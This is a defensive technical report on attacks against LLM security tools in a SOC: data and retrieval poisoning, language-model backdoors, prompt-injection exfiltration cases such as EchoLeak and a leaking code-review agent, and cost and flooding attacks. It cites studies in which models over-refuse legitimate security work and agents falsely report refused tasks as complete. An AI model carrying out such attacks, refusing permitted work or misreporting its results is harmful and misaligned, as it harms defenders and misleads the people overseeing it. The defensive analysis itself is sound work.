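Bad behaviour can remain in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, after the poisoned data is removed. In the other four rows, the attack doesn't change the weights, and the problem stops when the model no longer reads the planted text.

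The "feasible" label for tool data is misleadingly low. MITRE's definition of tool data includes knowledge bases and search indexes that an agent queries, and these often serve as retrieval stores. The same false document could therefore fall under a demonstrated technique if software fetches it automatically and a feasible one if an agent requests it, so a SOC should treat the two techniques as equally well evidenced.

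### Malicious tools and honest tools with bad data

ATLAS has a separate entry, AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), for a tool that is itself malicious. Suppose a triage assistant looks up an outside address in a threat-intelligence service. If an attacker has added a false "harmless" record to the service's database, the lookup tool works correctly but returns bad data. The tool is malicious if the attacker has tampered with it so that it reports certain addresses as harmless whatever the database contains.

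A malicious tool can cause harm through its description, its code or its responses. An agent may read parts of the tool's description that the user never sees, and those parts can change how the agent uses other tools, even if it never calls the malicious one. Malicious code can cause harm without misleading the model, as in MITRE's example of an email tool that sends the requested message and silently copies it to the attacker. MITRE marks malicious code as realized, malicious descriptions as demonstrated and malicious responses as feasible.

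An agent can't tell a malicious tool from a database with bad data, because in both cases a trusted lookup returns a wrong answer. An analyst can often tell them apart by querying the database directly, but not if an outside company runs both and the customer can reach the database only through the tool.

### When an injected message becomes poisoning

Poisoning often happens through prompt injection, as when an injected instruction makes an agent save a false memory. An attack is usually classed as poisoning, rather than only injection, if its effect persists beyond the session. Ruan and colleagues make this distinction in their tests of a self-updating defence for agents. Their indirect injection tests use hostile text from the current task, while in their memory tests the attacker may have planted the text in an earlier session.

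The term "session" has no fixed meaning. A chat thread can continue over several sessions, and ATLAS classifies thread poisoning as context poisoning even though its effect ends with the thread. The example tool has no sessions in the ordinary sense, because it builds a new prompt for every alert.

An attacker's text can also persist outside the tool's memory. A username from a failed login may stay in the SIEM for months, and any assistant that searches the logs could read it again. MITRE covers this under Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), which includes text that remains on the victim's systems and affects several tools.

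A better test for poisoning is whether a later task reads what the attacker left behind. If text in a username gets the tool to close the alert that contains it, the attack is prompt injection. If a later search retrieves the same username and it misleads an assistant again, the attacker has also poisoned a tool's data. A wrong verdict saved as a past case also counts as poisoning.

Text that instructs a model can be both prompt injection and poisoning if it stays in a training set, retrieval store or memory. Nobody can know in advance whether a later task will read it, so a SOC that finds an injection should look for stored copies immediately, as well as recheck the verdict that exposed it.

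### Targeted errors, backdoors and general loss of accuracy

Let *D* be a detector trained on clean data and *D′* the same detector trained on poisoned data. The attacker may want one of these results:

- **General loss of accuracy:** *D′* makes more mistakes than *D* on ordinary inputs.
- **Targeted error:** *D′* misjudges an item or group the attacker chose, and otherwise behaves like *D*.
- **Backdoor:** *D′* behaves like *D* until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants.

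A SOC will probably notice a general loss of accuracy. The other two are harder to find, because the detector still does well on ordinary tests.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) shows how this could affect alert triage. Karlsen and Eilertsen further trained (fine-tuned) two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on poisoned data that taught them to dismiss true alerts from one user. This could count as a targeted error, since it affects one user's alerts, or as a backdoor with the username as its trigger. They warn that such a model can look like an improvement. A SOC avoids this route if it uses a commercial model without fine-tuning it, but it still depends on the vendor's training data.

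### The VirusTotal case

The best-known report of poisoning in the security industry is also one of the least documented. MITRE's *VirusTotal Poisoning* credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee, and ATLAS dates it to 2020. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal in a short time.

The samples contained equivalent text strings, their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. The researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting program to turn one file into many variants. Some variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors still classified them as the same ransomware.

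MITRE concluded that the variants had poisoned the models used to identify the family, but the evidence for this is thin. Neither MITRE's original entry nor the ATLAS version names the ransomware, gives the number of files or identifies a model that behaved differently afterwards. The original entry lists its source as "None", and the ATLAS version has no references.

The vendors may have matched the variants to existing signatures, which would not require any model to have learned from them. The motive is also unknown. Someone testing ways to evade antivirus products, or trying out the rewriting program, could have left the same traces as someone trying to poison a dataset.

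A later survey, *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), cites the case less cautiously, as a specific example of data poisoning. ATLAS also bases its "realized" label for training data poisoning on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist language from Twitter users. But Tay wasn't a security tool, so the label is weak evidence that anyone has poisoned one.

Later experiments show that the route is plausible. Many developers label their training data by counting how many of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flag each file. In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues altered harmless Android apps so that they stayed harmless but were flagged by an average of 20 engines. The researchers then added these apps to the training data of several malware detectors.

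Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the detectors' performance by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. Poisoning 0.015% was enough to make a detector flag a particular harmless app. That is at most six apps, since the whole dataset had about 40,000. Existing defences could not remove the poisoned samples without a loss of accuracy that Lan and colleagues consider unacceptable in a real product.

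These were conventional classifiers, and the attacks caused false alarms rather than missed malware. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) also found malware classifiers susceptible to poisoning, using altered Windows malware.

### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested researchers' earlier assumption that poisoning a language model requires a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

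The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also trained additional models at the two smaller sizes, using either half or double the usual amount of clean data. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

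The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to a SOC that fine-tunes its own model, because it suggests that adding more clean examples won't dilute the poisoned ones.

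The study tested a narrow range of behaviour. Gibberish from a triage assistant would be a nuisance, but analysts would notice it. A model that wrongly closes alerts from one attacker is much more dangerous, and producing one might take more or fewer poisoned documents. The pretrained models also didn't go through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might remove the backdoor. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

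The example tool handles about 300,000 alerts a month, so poisoning 0.015% of them would take 45 alerts. Anyone can cause that many with failed logins, but the attacker would also need the SOC to record the wrong verdict for them. Neither experiment used a model that scores alerts, so the number needed in practice could be very different.

### Poisoned write-ups and threat intelligence

A single document can be enough to poison a retrieval store. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested agents that look for weaknesses in software and retrieve advice from a store of 8,651 security write-ups. The tasks were 11 hacking challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they wrote one false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes. Each write-up made a false technical claim in the style of a real one and contained no instructions to the model.

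In one comparison, the agents had a false write-up and no correct ones to contradict it. Claude adopted the false claim in all five challenges it attempted, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine of theirs. In four of the nine, the agent dismissed a real weakness. In the others, it pursued the wrong target or reasoned from a false premise.

The agents did better when they could check a claim. They could reject one that contradicted the code they were given, which is why one of the write-ups that had fooled Claude failed in a fuller test. When only background knowledge could refute a claim, the result depended on the model, and Claude Opus 4 accepted some claims that the newer Opus 4.6 rejected. Both models accepted claims about outside software they couldn't inspect. Park and colleagues also tried telling the agent to verify claims and giving it several sources. Both measures helped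 when better evidence existed, but were less useful for new vulnerabilities that few people had written about.

When the example tool looks up past cases for a common alert, such as repeated failed logins, a false case will usually appear beside four true ones. Rare alerts, which are often the most important, may have only one close match, so a single false case can more easily mislead the tool.

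Threat intelligence, meaning reports and data about attackers and their methods, has the same problem with new information. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can't check a report about a new threat against existing ones, and that attackers can easily copy the usual format. They cite research in which people, whatever their background, couldn't tell generated reports from real ones. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* describes how researchers used a model as old as GPT-2, from 2019, to generate fake reports and poison a system that extracts facts from such reports.

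AuthRank therefore scores each document by its source. It adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links between them. A language model estimates how closely each newer document continues the discussion in an older one, and this becomes the weight of a link, *w*. With *n* documents in the store, the basic score of document *i* is:

*score*(*i*) = 0.15/*n* + 0.85 × Σ [*w*(*j*,*i*) / *W*(*j*)] × *score*(*j*)

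The sum covers every newer document *j* that builds on *i*, and *W*(*j*) is the total weight of the links from *j* to older documents. A document therefore scores well if other high-scoring documents build on it. AuthRank then lowers the scores of old documents and raises those of documents whose authors have a good record. The system retrieves the passages most similar to the question, taking twice as many as it needs, and keeps the half with the highest scores.

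On a general question-answering dataset with planted falsehoods, this improved accuracy by about 10–15%. Jia and colleagues also asked the model five questions about hacking groups, and it answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only poisoned documents, all with low scores, and gave no answer rather than a wrong one.

Five questions are too few to show that the method works for threat intelligence, and the tests assumed an attacker who didn't know about the scoring. Reputable sources can still be poisoned. Wikipedia was the top correct source for two of the questions, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text. Attackers can also build a reputation first, which MITRE lists as AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111). A genuine report on a new threat has no later documents to support it, so its score depends heavily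 on its author's record.

### Finding and undoing contamination

Poisoned weights are the hardest to deal with. MITRE recommends cleaning the data before each round of training, recording where it came from and who changed it, and testing the finished model for backdoors. Random checks on verdicts are a poor substitute. If poisoning led the example tool to close 20 true alerts a month from one account, analysts rechecking 2% of verdicts, the SOC's rate, would have only about a one in three chance each month of seeing any of them. They would do better to compare the tool's closure rates across accounts and plant test alerts for the most important accounts.

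Deleting the bad data doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it. The SOC has to restore an earlier model or retrain without the poisoned items, so it needs saved copies of its models and their training data. More training on clean data may not be enough. In Souly and colleagues' tests, such training weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

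With a retrieval store, the SOC can delete the false document and recheck every verdict that used it. This requires a record of which passages went into each prompt. For the example tool, that is 50,000 short entries a day, which is easy to store. Cleanup is harder after False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), in which an attacker hides a fake document inside an ordinary one. The fake has no entry of its own to delete, so the SOC has to find and remove the document that contains it. If that document came from an outside feed, the SOC also has to block it there, or the next update may bring it back.

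For an agent's memory, MITRE recommends recording the source of every change and keeping earlier versions known to be good. Warning signs include unusually frequent updates and an agent that repeatedly writes its own memories. The owner can then isolate suspicious entries or restore an earlier version. Ending a contaminated conversation and starting a new one removes the planted text, unless it has also reached the agent's memory. The SOC should keep separate logs of conversations, because attackers can edit chat histories to hide what they did.

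Ruan and colleagues developed a defence that reduced the success rate of memory attacks to 6.7%. Their tests began with the false memory already in place and measured whether the agent acted on it, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could plant one or how soon anyone would find it.

Bad data that a tool returns has to be corrected at the source. If the source is an outside service, the SOC can only report the error and use a second service in the meantime. If the source is the SOC's own logs, the SOC should keep the record as evidence and stop the field containing the bad data from reaching the model. The SOC has to remove a malicious tool from every machine that uses it, because installed copies keep working after a public registry removes the original. It should also replace any passwords and keys the tool could read.

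## Exfiltration through a security tool

Exfiltration means taking private data out of an organisation without permission. LLM security tools are attractive targets because they gather sensitive data from many systems, so an attacker could take more than the passwords and keys a tool can read.

Logs can contain passwords, because people sometimes type one into the username box and the SIEM records it as the username of a failed login. A tool that reads code or scan results has a list of unfixed weaknesses. Detection rules show which behaviour raises an alert, so an intruder who has read them can try to avoid that behaviour. Case notes can reveal whether the SOC has noticed a break-in and what it plans to do. The tool also needs access tokens, which let software log in to the SIEM and other systems.

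MITRE ATLAS has several entries for stealing credentials from AI systems. RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) covers passwords accidentally added to a retrieval store in an internal document. AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) covers those an agent can find through its tools, for instance in email or shared files. In Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083), the attacker reads the agent's settings, where developers often leave keys for convenience. Someone who can open the settings file doesn't have to fool the model, so the defence is to keep the keys in a dedicated secrets manager. MITRE marks all three techniques as demonstrated.

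### Three meanings of exfiltration

People use the word for three different things:

- **Extraction through queries:** the attacker asks a model many questions and uses the answers to copy it or to work out what was in its training data.
- **Leakage in answers:** the model puts private data into a reply to someone who shouldn't see it.
- **Sending data out:** an agent passes data to an outsider through one of its tools, or its reply includes content, such as an image, that the user's screen loads automatically from an outside server.

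The table matches these to the July 2026 release of ATLAS, which has separate entries for the two ways of sending data out.

| Meaning | ATLAS entry | Added | Maturity | Does it need a prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction through queries | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | May 2021 | Realized | No |
| Leakage in answers | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | October 2023 | Demonstrated | Not if the attacker can simply ask |
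| Sending data out through the screen | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | April 2025 | Demonstrated | Usually |
| Sending data out through tools | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | September 2025 | Realized | Not if the tool itself is malicious |

MITRE labels extraction "realized", but of its three sub-techniques, only copying a model has that label. The other two, working out whether a particular item was in the training data and reconstructing that data, are labeled "feasible". A SOC that trains a scoring model on its own alerts probably cares more about the alerts than the model, and the evidence for theft of that data is weaker than the main label suggests. LLM Data Leakage partly overlaps with extraction, though, because it also covers a language model that reveals its training data.

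MITRE also gives inconsistent labels to attacks that obtain the tool's instructions, which may describe what the SOC treats as harmless. It marks extracting the instructions (AML.T0056) as feasible and discovering them (AML.T0069.002) as demonstrated. A SOC should treat both as demonstrated, since the attacker ends up with the same text either way.

### Why only some of them need an injection

Whether an attacker needs a prompt injection depends mostly on whether they can see the tool's answers. An attacker who can see them can extract the model by asking permitted questions and recording the answers. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's scoring model only had to collect the scores that the product wrote into email headers.

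A tool can leak data just as simply through its answers. If a triage assistant searches every case in the SOC, an employee who should see only some of them, or an outsider with a stolen account, may get the rest by asking. Either would need a direct injection only if the assistant had instructions to refuse such requests.

Stealing data is harder for an outsider with no account, who has to plant text that influences the model and also find a way to get the data out. An intruder who only wants an alert closed can skip the second step, because the closure helps even if the intruder never sees the verdict. With a malicious tool, the attacker doesn't need to plant text, because the tool's own code can send the data.

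### EchoLeak

The best-documented case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. It isn't a security tool, but like many triage assistants it retrieves internal documents and places them in a prompt alongside text from outsiders. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw that the research team Aim Labs found in Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak private data while answering an unrelated question, without the employee clicking on anything ("zero-click").

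The flaw exposed whatever was in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history, any files and messages it had retrieved, and the names of the user and the company. Only employees could use Copilot, but this gave little protection because anyone could email them. The attack also got past several defences, including an injection filter and restrictions on outside links and images.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record, lists two severity scores. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores are based on a serious loss of confidentiality that requires no action by the user. Microsoft's is higher because the company also counted a small loss of integrity and treated the damage as spreading beyond the faulty component, which seems right because the private data came from mailboxes and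 file stores that had no flaw themselves.

Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft runs the service, so it could check this better than its customers could. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

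Ravia calls such a flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Aim Labs developed a product to block this threat, so it has a commercial interest in presenting it as new. The term is still useful because it suggests a rule that developers can build into software, namely that text from outside the company should not control what happens to data from inside it. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, recommends separating trusted from untrusted text, along with better filtering and tighter limits on what the model's output can do.

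Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another Copilot flaw in June 2026, after EchoLeak was fixed. Microsoft had already fixed the new flaw, and nobody was known to have exploited it. Microsoft rated it critical but scored it only 6.5. The National Vulnerability Database's scoring of the two flaws differs only in that the newer one required the user to do something.

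### A security reviewer that leaked secrets

Claude Code Security Review is much closer to the tools in a SOC. This Anthropic tool automatically reviews code changes proposed on GitHub, a site where developers share and work on code. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes a related command that checks code for common weaknesses such as SQL injection.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a prompt injection attack on this tool and on coding agents from Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked on all three. The attack exposed secrets, which are the keys and passwords that automated software uses.

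According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100 for reporting it. Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. All three companies fixed the flaw, but by the weekend after the disclosure, none had published a security advisory or an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Unlike EchoLeak, the flaw therefore had no official record of whether attackers had used it, and customers who rely on the catalogue to learn about flaws wouldn't have heard about it.

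GitHub's default settings limit the exposure, but projects that accept changes from many collaborators or let the agent read comments remain exposed. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* documentation says the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. The documentation recommends that a maintainer approve each outside contribution before the tool runs.

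This advice is sensible, but it makes the tool much less useful. Changes from strangers most need a security review, and the maintainer now has to check them for planted text before the tool can review them.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining three capabilities in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. With all three, planted text can get the model to collect private data and send it out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails, even if the model follows the planted text.

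A defender can apply this check knowing only what the system reads and where its output can go. This is useful because nobody can measure with much confidence how well a model resists injection. The table applies the check to four tools, including the assistant that Banstola and colleagues built for a university SOC.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
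| Microsoft 365 Copilot before the fix | Company email, files and chats | Email from outsiders | Content that the employee's browser loads |
| Claude Code Security Review | The code and a key to the owner's Claude account | Proposed changes | Comments on the change, which anyone can read if the project is public |
| University triage assistant | Logs, and the names of device owners | Text in alerts | Lookups in outside threat-intelligence services |
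| Example tool | Account histories and past cases | Username and user agent | Possibly the analyst's screen |

The university assistant is read-only, but it can still leak data because each lookup sends a search term to another organisation. MITRE's entry on exfiltration through tools covers those "capable of performing write operations", so a team that followed the wording could miss lookups. The assistant only needs to send an address, and ordinary software can take that straight from the alert and check its format, so the model can't add anything.

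Splitting a tool in two doesn't necessarily separate the three capabilities. Suppose one model reads hostile alerts and writes summaries, and another reads the summaries, searches private logs and sends email. If planted text survives in a summary, the pair has all three capabilities, although neither model does on its own. The check should therefore cover everything that outside text can reach.

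The check also misses thefts that don't require planting anything, such as an employee asking for cases they shouldn't see or someone copying a model through its public interface. It covers only theft, so a tool could pass and still close real alerts or disable the wrong account.

### The cheapest part to remove

In the example tool, the prompt for the 9:14 alert includes private data from the history of the employee's account and from five past cases about other people. The whole exchange takes 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, so one leak could expose a few pages at most, though leaks from further alerts could expose other cases. An assistant that could search the whole SIEM could expose far more.

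The SOC can't remove all the untrusted content, because much of it is evidence. But leaving usernames from failed logins out of the prompt would keep passwords typed into the username field by mistake from reaching the model. It also helps against injection.

Removing the private data would make the verdicts worse. The verdict that morning was correct because of the password change at 8:50 and the four similar cases. The SOC could mask passwords and names in the past cases with little downside, but removing the cases themselves would reduce accuracy.

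The outward channel is the easiest to remove, since the example tool hardly needs one. The tool has no email or web search, and its output goes to the case store and to analysts. The main risk is that an analyst opens a case and the screen loads an image or displays a link that the model wrote. Showing the model's sentence as plain text prevents both, and analysts lose almost nothing. The SOC should also block the tool's server from making outside connections except to services it needs, such as the model provider's service if the model runs elsewhere.

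The case of GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, suggests closing this channel completely. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes an early leak in the code editor version, which GitHub fixed by blocking images from untrusted sites. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* then reported a flaw in the version on GitHub's website, rated 9.6 for severity, that exposed secrets and private source code. The attack used GitHub's own infrastructure to get around the restrictions on outside content. According to MintMCP, GitHub responded by turning off images in the chat altogether in August 2025, two months after the report. EchoLeak also got past a list of approved sites, so a SOC shouldn't rely on such a list when plain text would do.

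An attacker can still tell from outside when the tool disables an account or disconnects a machine from the network. These actions reveal something about the tool's verdict but can't transmit a page of case notes, so their visibility is a poor reason to give up automatic responses.

A new feature could easily reopen the channel. If the SOC let the tool email employees to ask whether they had changed their passwords, the model might be able to choose the recipient and the wording. Ordinary software should instead take the address from the staff directory and send a fixed message, so the model decides only whether to send it.

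## Denial of service, cost attacks and alert flooding

An attacker who can't change a security tool's verdicts or get data out of it may still be able to stop it from reading an alert in time. A denial-of-service attack does this by using up a resource the tool depends on. An LLM security tool has four such resources that an attacker could target.

| Target | How an attacker uses it up | ATLAS entry | Maturity, July 2026 |
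|---|---|---|---|
| The service's capacity | Many requests, or a few that need a lot of computing | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | Demonstrated |
| The owner's budget | The same requests, when the owner pays by use | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Feasible |
| The analysts' attention | Junk data that triggers detections or requests for approval | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) | Feasible |
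| The model's willingness to answer | Text that leads to a refusal or an error | None of these three fits | None |

A flood of requests creates a backlog if the tool has a fixed capacity. If the tool runs on a cloud service that adds computing power automatically, the requests get through and the owner gets a larger bill. Researchers also call an attack that raises the bill this way a denial-of-wallet attack, the term used in the subtitle of *Persistent Billable State* (2026).

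MITRE divides Cost Harvesting into three sub-techniques, which it also marks as feasible. Excessive Queries covers large numbers of requests that each use little compute. Resource-Intensive Queries covers a few requests that each use a lot, which are harder to detect by counting requests. In Agentic Resource Consumption, the attacker gets an agent to make needless tool calls or to keep giving itself more work.

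The maturity labels exaggerate the difference in evidence. One case study of Denial of AI Service concerns MathGPT, an app that answered maths questions by running code written by a language model. Someone got the model to write a program that never ended, and the app stopped responding until its server restarted. On a service that bills by the minute, the same attack would have been cost harvesting. A later release may have raised the "feasible" labels, but a SOC has no reason to wait for higher labels before planning for alert flooding.

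### Resource attacks in tests

*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) outlines how research on these attacks developed. Early attacks made a chatbot write very long answers, which were easy to notice. A later attack made the model do more hidden reasoning while its visible answer stayed correct. The maximum length of a single answer limited the cost of both kinds of attack. An agent can run up much higher costs because it may call tools many times for one task.

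The output of those tools can also stay in the agent's prompt, so the owner pays for the model to reread it at each later step. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) points out that this kind of attack can succeed even if the agent completes its task. A SOC that checks only whether verdicts are correct would miss such an attack, so SOCs should also record how many tokens each alert uses.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) cites research in which attackers made responses up to 280 times slower. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that planted text could slow agents by a factor of up to 148 and make the guardrails that check their actions use 13 to 63 times as many tokens.

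Neither result comes from a SOC, and both delay figures are maximums. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is little evidence from deployed systems about resource attacks delivered through an agent's third-party add-ons. It also criticises existing evaluations for rarely separating the resources an agent used from whether it completed the task correctly.

In July 2026 MITRE added a mitigation called Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036). It recommends limiting input, output, running time, tool calls and spending across the whole workflow, because one request can start many others.

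Suppose an attacker could trigger alerts that each took the example tool 80,000 tokens to process, 20 times the usual amount. The tool has 20 million tokens to spare on a normal day, so 250 such alerts would use them up. With a cap of 8,000 tokens per alert, the attacker would need 2,500. But the tool may hit the cap before it reaches a verdict, so the SOC still has to decide what happens to those alerts.

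### When the model refuses to answer

A refusal takes very little computing power, but like an overload, it leaves the alert unread. Whoever wrote the Shai-Hulud package apparently tried to cause refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that models also refuse legitimate security work when nobody is trying to make them refuse.

A study of 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a college competition found that the models failed to help with 291 (12.2%), counting flat refusals, polite deflections and vague advice. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack), 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests about log analysis. A SOC therefore has more reason to worry about refusals from its file analyser than from its triage assistant.

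The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so current models may have very different rates. Even among these three, the rate ranged from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude.

Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't seem to help. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from the refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model can answer a request it refused the first time. Still, many developers put such a statement in a security tool's instructions, and they should test the tool with and without it.

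An analyst who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may skip the step and report the task as complete. The software around the model should count refusals and errors separately from verdicts, and notify the SOC if they suddenly increase.

### Alert volume and analysts' attention

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives figures on alert volume and covers about 16.9 million SOC alerts. Its unnamed authors write about their own customers and system, so they probably sell security services and benefit if the problem looks urgent.

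About 73,000 of the alerts (0.43%) were related to AI. They came from companies' everyday use of AI, such as coding agents that open command lines and read stored passwords. The authors classified 94.1% of them as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. These figures show how much noise AI adds, but they do not measure how often attackers flood a SOC on purpose.

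AI-related alerts increased by 685% between February and June 2026. The Hacker News gives this figure both for their number and for their share of all alerts. Both can be right only if the total number of alerts hardly changed. If 0.43% of its alerts were AI-related, the example tool would get 43 of them a day. A 685% increase would bring that to about 340, far below the 5,000 extra alerts the tool can handle.

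According to the article, detection software can't distinguish a coding agent's legitimate work from the early stages of an intrusion. The repeated false alarms add to alert fatigue and make analysts trust the tool less, which could help an attacker.

MITRE's entry on chaff data includes flooding people with requests to approve an agent's actions. Requiring approval helps protect against a misled agent, but if every minor action needs it, an attacker can hide the important request among hundreds of trivial ones. Approval works better when the SOC reserves it for actions that could do serious harm.

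### Why delays matter more for a security tool

A SOC may not realise that an alert is late, because nobody is waiting for that particular alert. During the delay, the intruder can keep guessing passwords or copying files. By contrast, customers notice immediately when a shopping chatbot stops working, and most of them can come back later.

The attacker also chooses when to start the flood, and can use it to hide another intrusion. MITRE allows for this in its definition of the Impact tactic, whose techniques may "provide cover for a confidentiality breach". Delaying one alert by a few hours may be enough, even if the tool never crashes.

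### Failing open and failing closed

A tool fails open if it lets unchecked items through as though they were harmless, and fails closed if it holds them until something or someone has checked them. An overloaded email filter that fails open delivers unchecked messages, while one that fails closed delays everybody's mail.

Zhou and colleagues found that a strict limit on the tokens a guardrail can use only changes how it fails, since it must then either let unchecked actions through (fail open) or deny service to legitimate users (fail closed). A flood can therefore get an attack past a tool that fails open, or stop the organisation's work if the tool fails closed.

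Failing closed is right when a delay does little harm and a mistake would be hard to undo. A proposed code change can usually wait an hour for its security review, and so can an agent's request to delete data. Failing open is right when stopping would probably do more harm than the attack, and some other protection remains. A hospital shouldn't lock doctors out of patient records because a tool that looks for suspicious logins can't keep up, as long as the hospital still checks passwords and logs who opens each record.

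The example tool should never close an alert it hasn't read, because leaving the alert open does no direct harm. It also shouldn't isolate a machine or disable an account just because an alert is unread, since anyone could then lock employees out by causing enough failed logins.

Leaving alerts open isn't enough by itself, because analysts still have to read them. At five minutes each, 5,000 alerts would take about 417 hours.

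### A day with twice the alerts

On a normal day, the example tool reads 10,000 alerts and uses 40 million of its 60 million tokens. Suppose an attacker causes another 10,000 alerts with failed logins, spread evenly from midnight to midnight. Demand rises to 80 million tokens. At 4,000 tokens per alert, the number left unread is:

20,000 − (60,000,000 ÷ 4,000) = 5,000

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the SOC could buy enough capacity to read everything for $160 that day instead of the usual $80. But if the tool marked one in twenty of the attacker's alerts as doubtful, analysts would have 500 more to read, or about 42 hours of work, so their time would be much scarcer than computing power.

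A monthly spending limit could also let a long flood shut the tool down completely. An allowance of 1,800 million tokens covers 60 million a day for a 30-day month. If a flood raised use to 80 million a day, the allowance would run out on the 23rd, and the tool would read nothing for the rest of the month.

If the SOC keeps the 60 million limit, the order of the queue determines which alerts go unread. If the tool read them in order of arrival, it would fall further behind every hour. It would reach the 9:14 alert at about 12:19 p.m., and anything that arrived after 6 p.m. would wait until the next day.

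The example tool instead puts the alerts with the highest scores first. Many SOCs order alerts by severity (how much harm the event would do if it were real), which has a similar effect on a flood. The table shows the best and worst cases for this kind of ordering. It also shows a budget of 200 alerts per source address, assuming the attacker uses ten addresses equally and no ordinary source exceeds the budget.

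| How the tool chooses | Attacker's alerts unread | Ordinary alerts unread | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 2,500 | 2,500 | 60 million |
| Severity or score, if the flood ranks lowest | 5,000 | 0 | 60 million |
| Severity or score, if the flood ranks highest | 0 | 5,000 | 60 million |
| Budget of 200 per source | 8,000 | 0 | 48 million |

Sorting alerts by severity or score works well against a flood of alerts that look trivial, but very badly against a flood that looks serious. It also doesn't help when a real attack gets a low score. The tool gave the 9:14 alert a low score, and probably would have even if someone had been guessing passwords.

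The budget per source leaves more alerts unread, but they all come from the attacker. The tool could then use its remaining 12 million tokens to read 3,000 of them, which brings the unread total back to 5,000.

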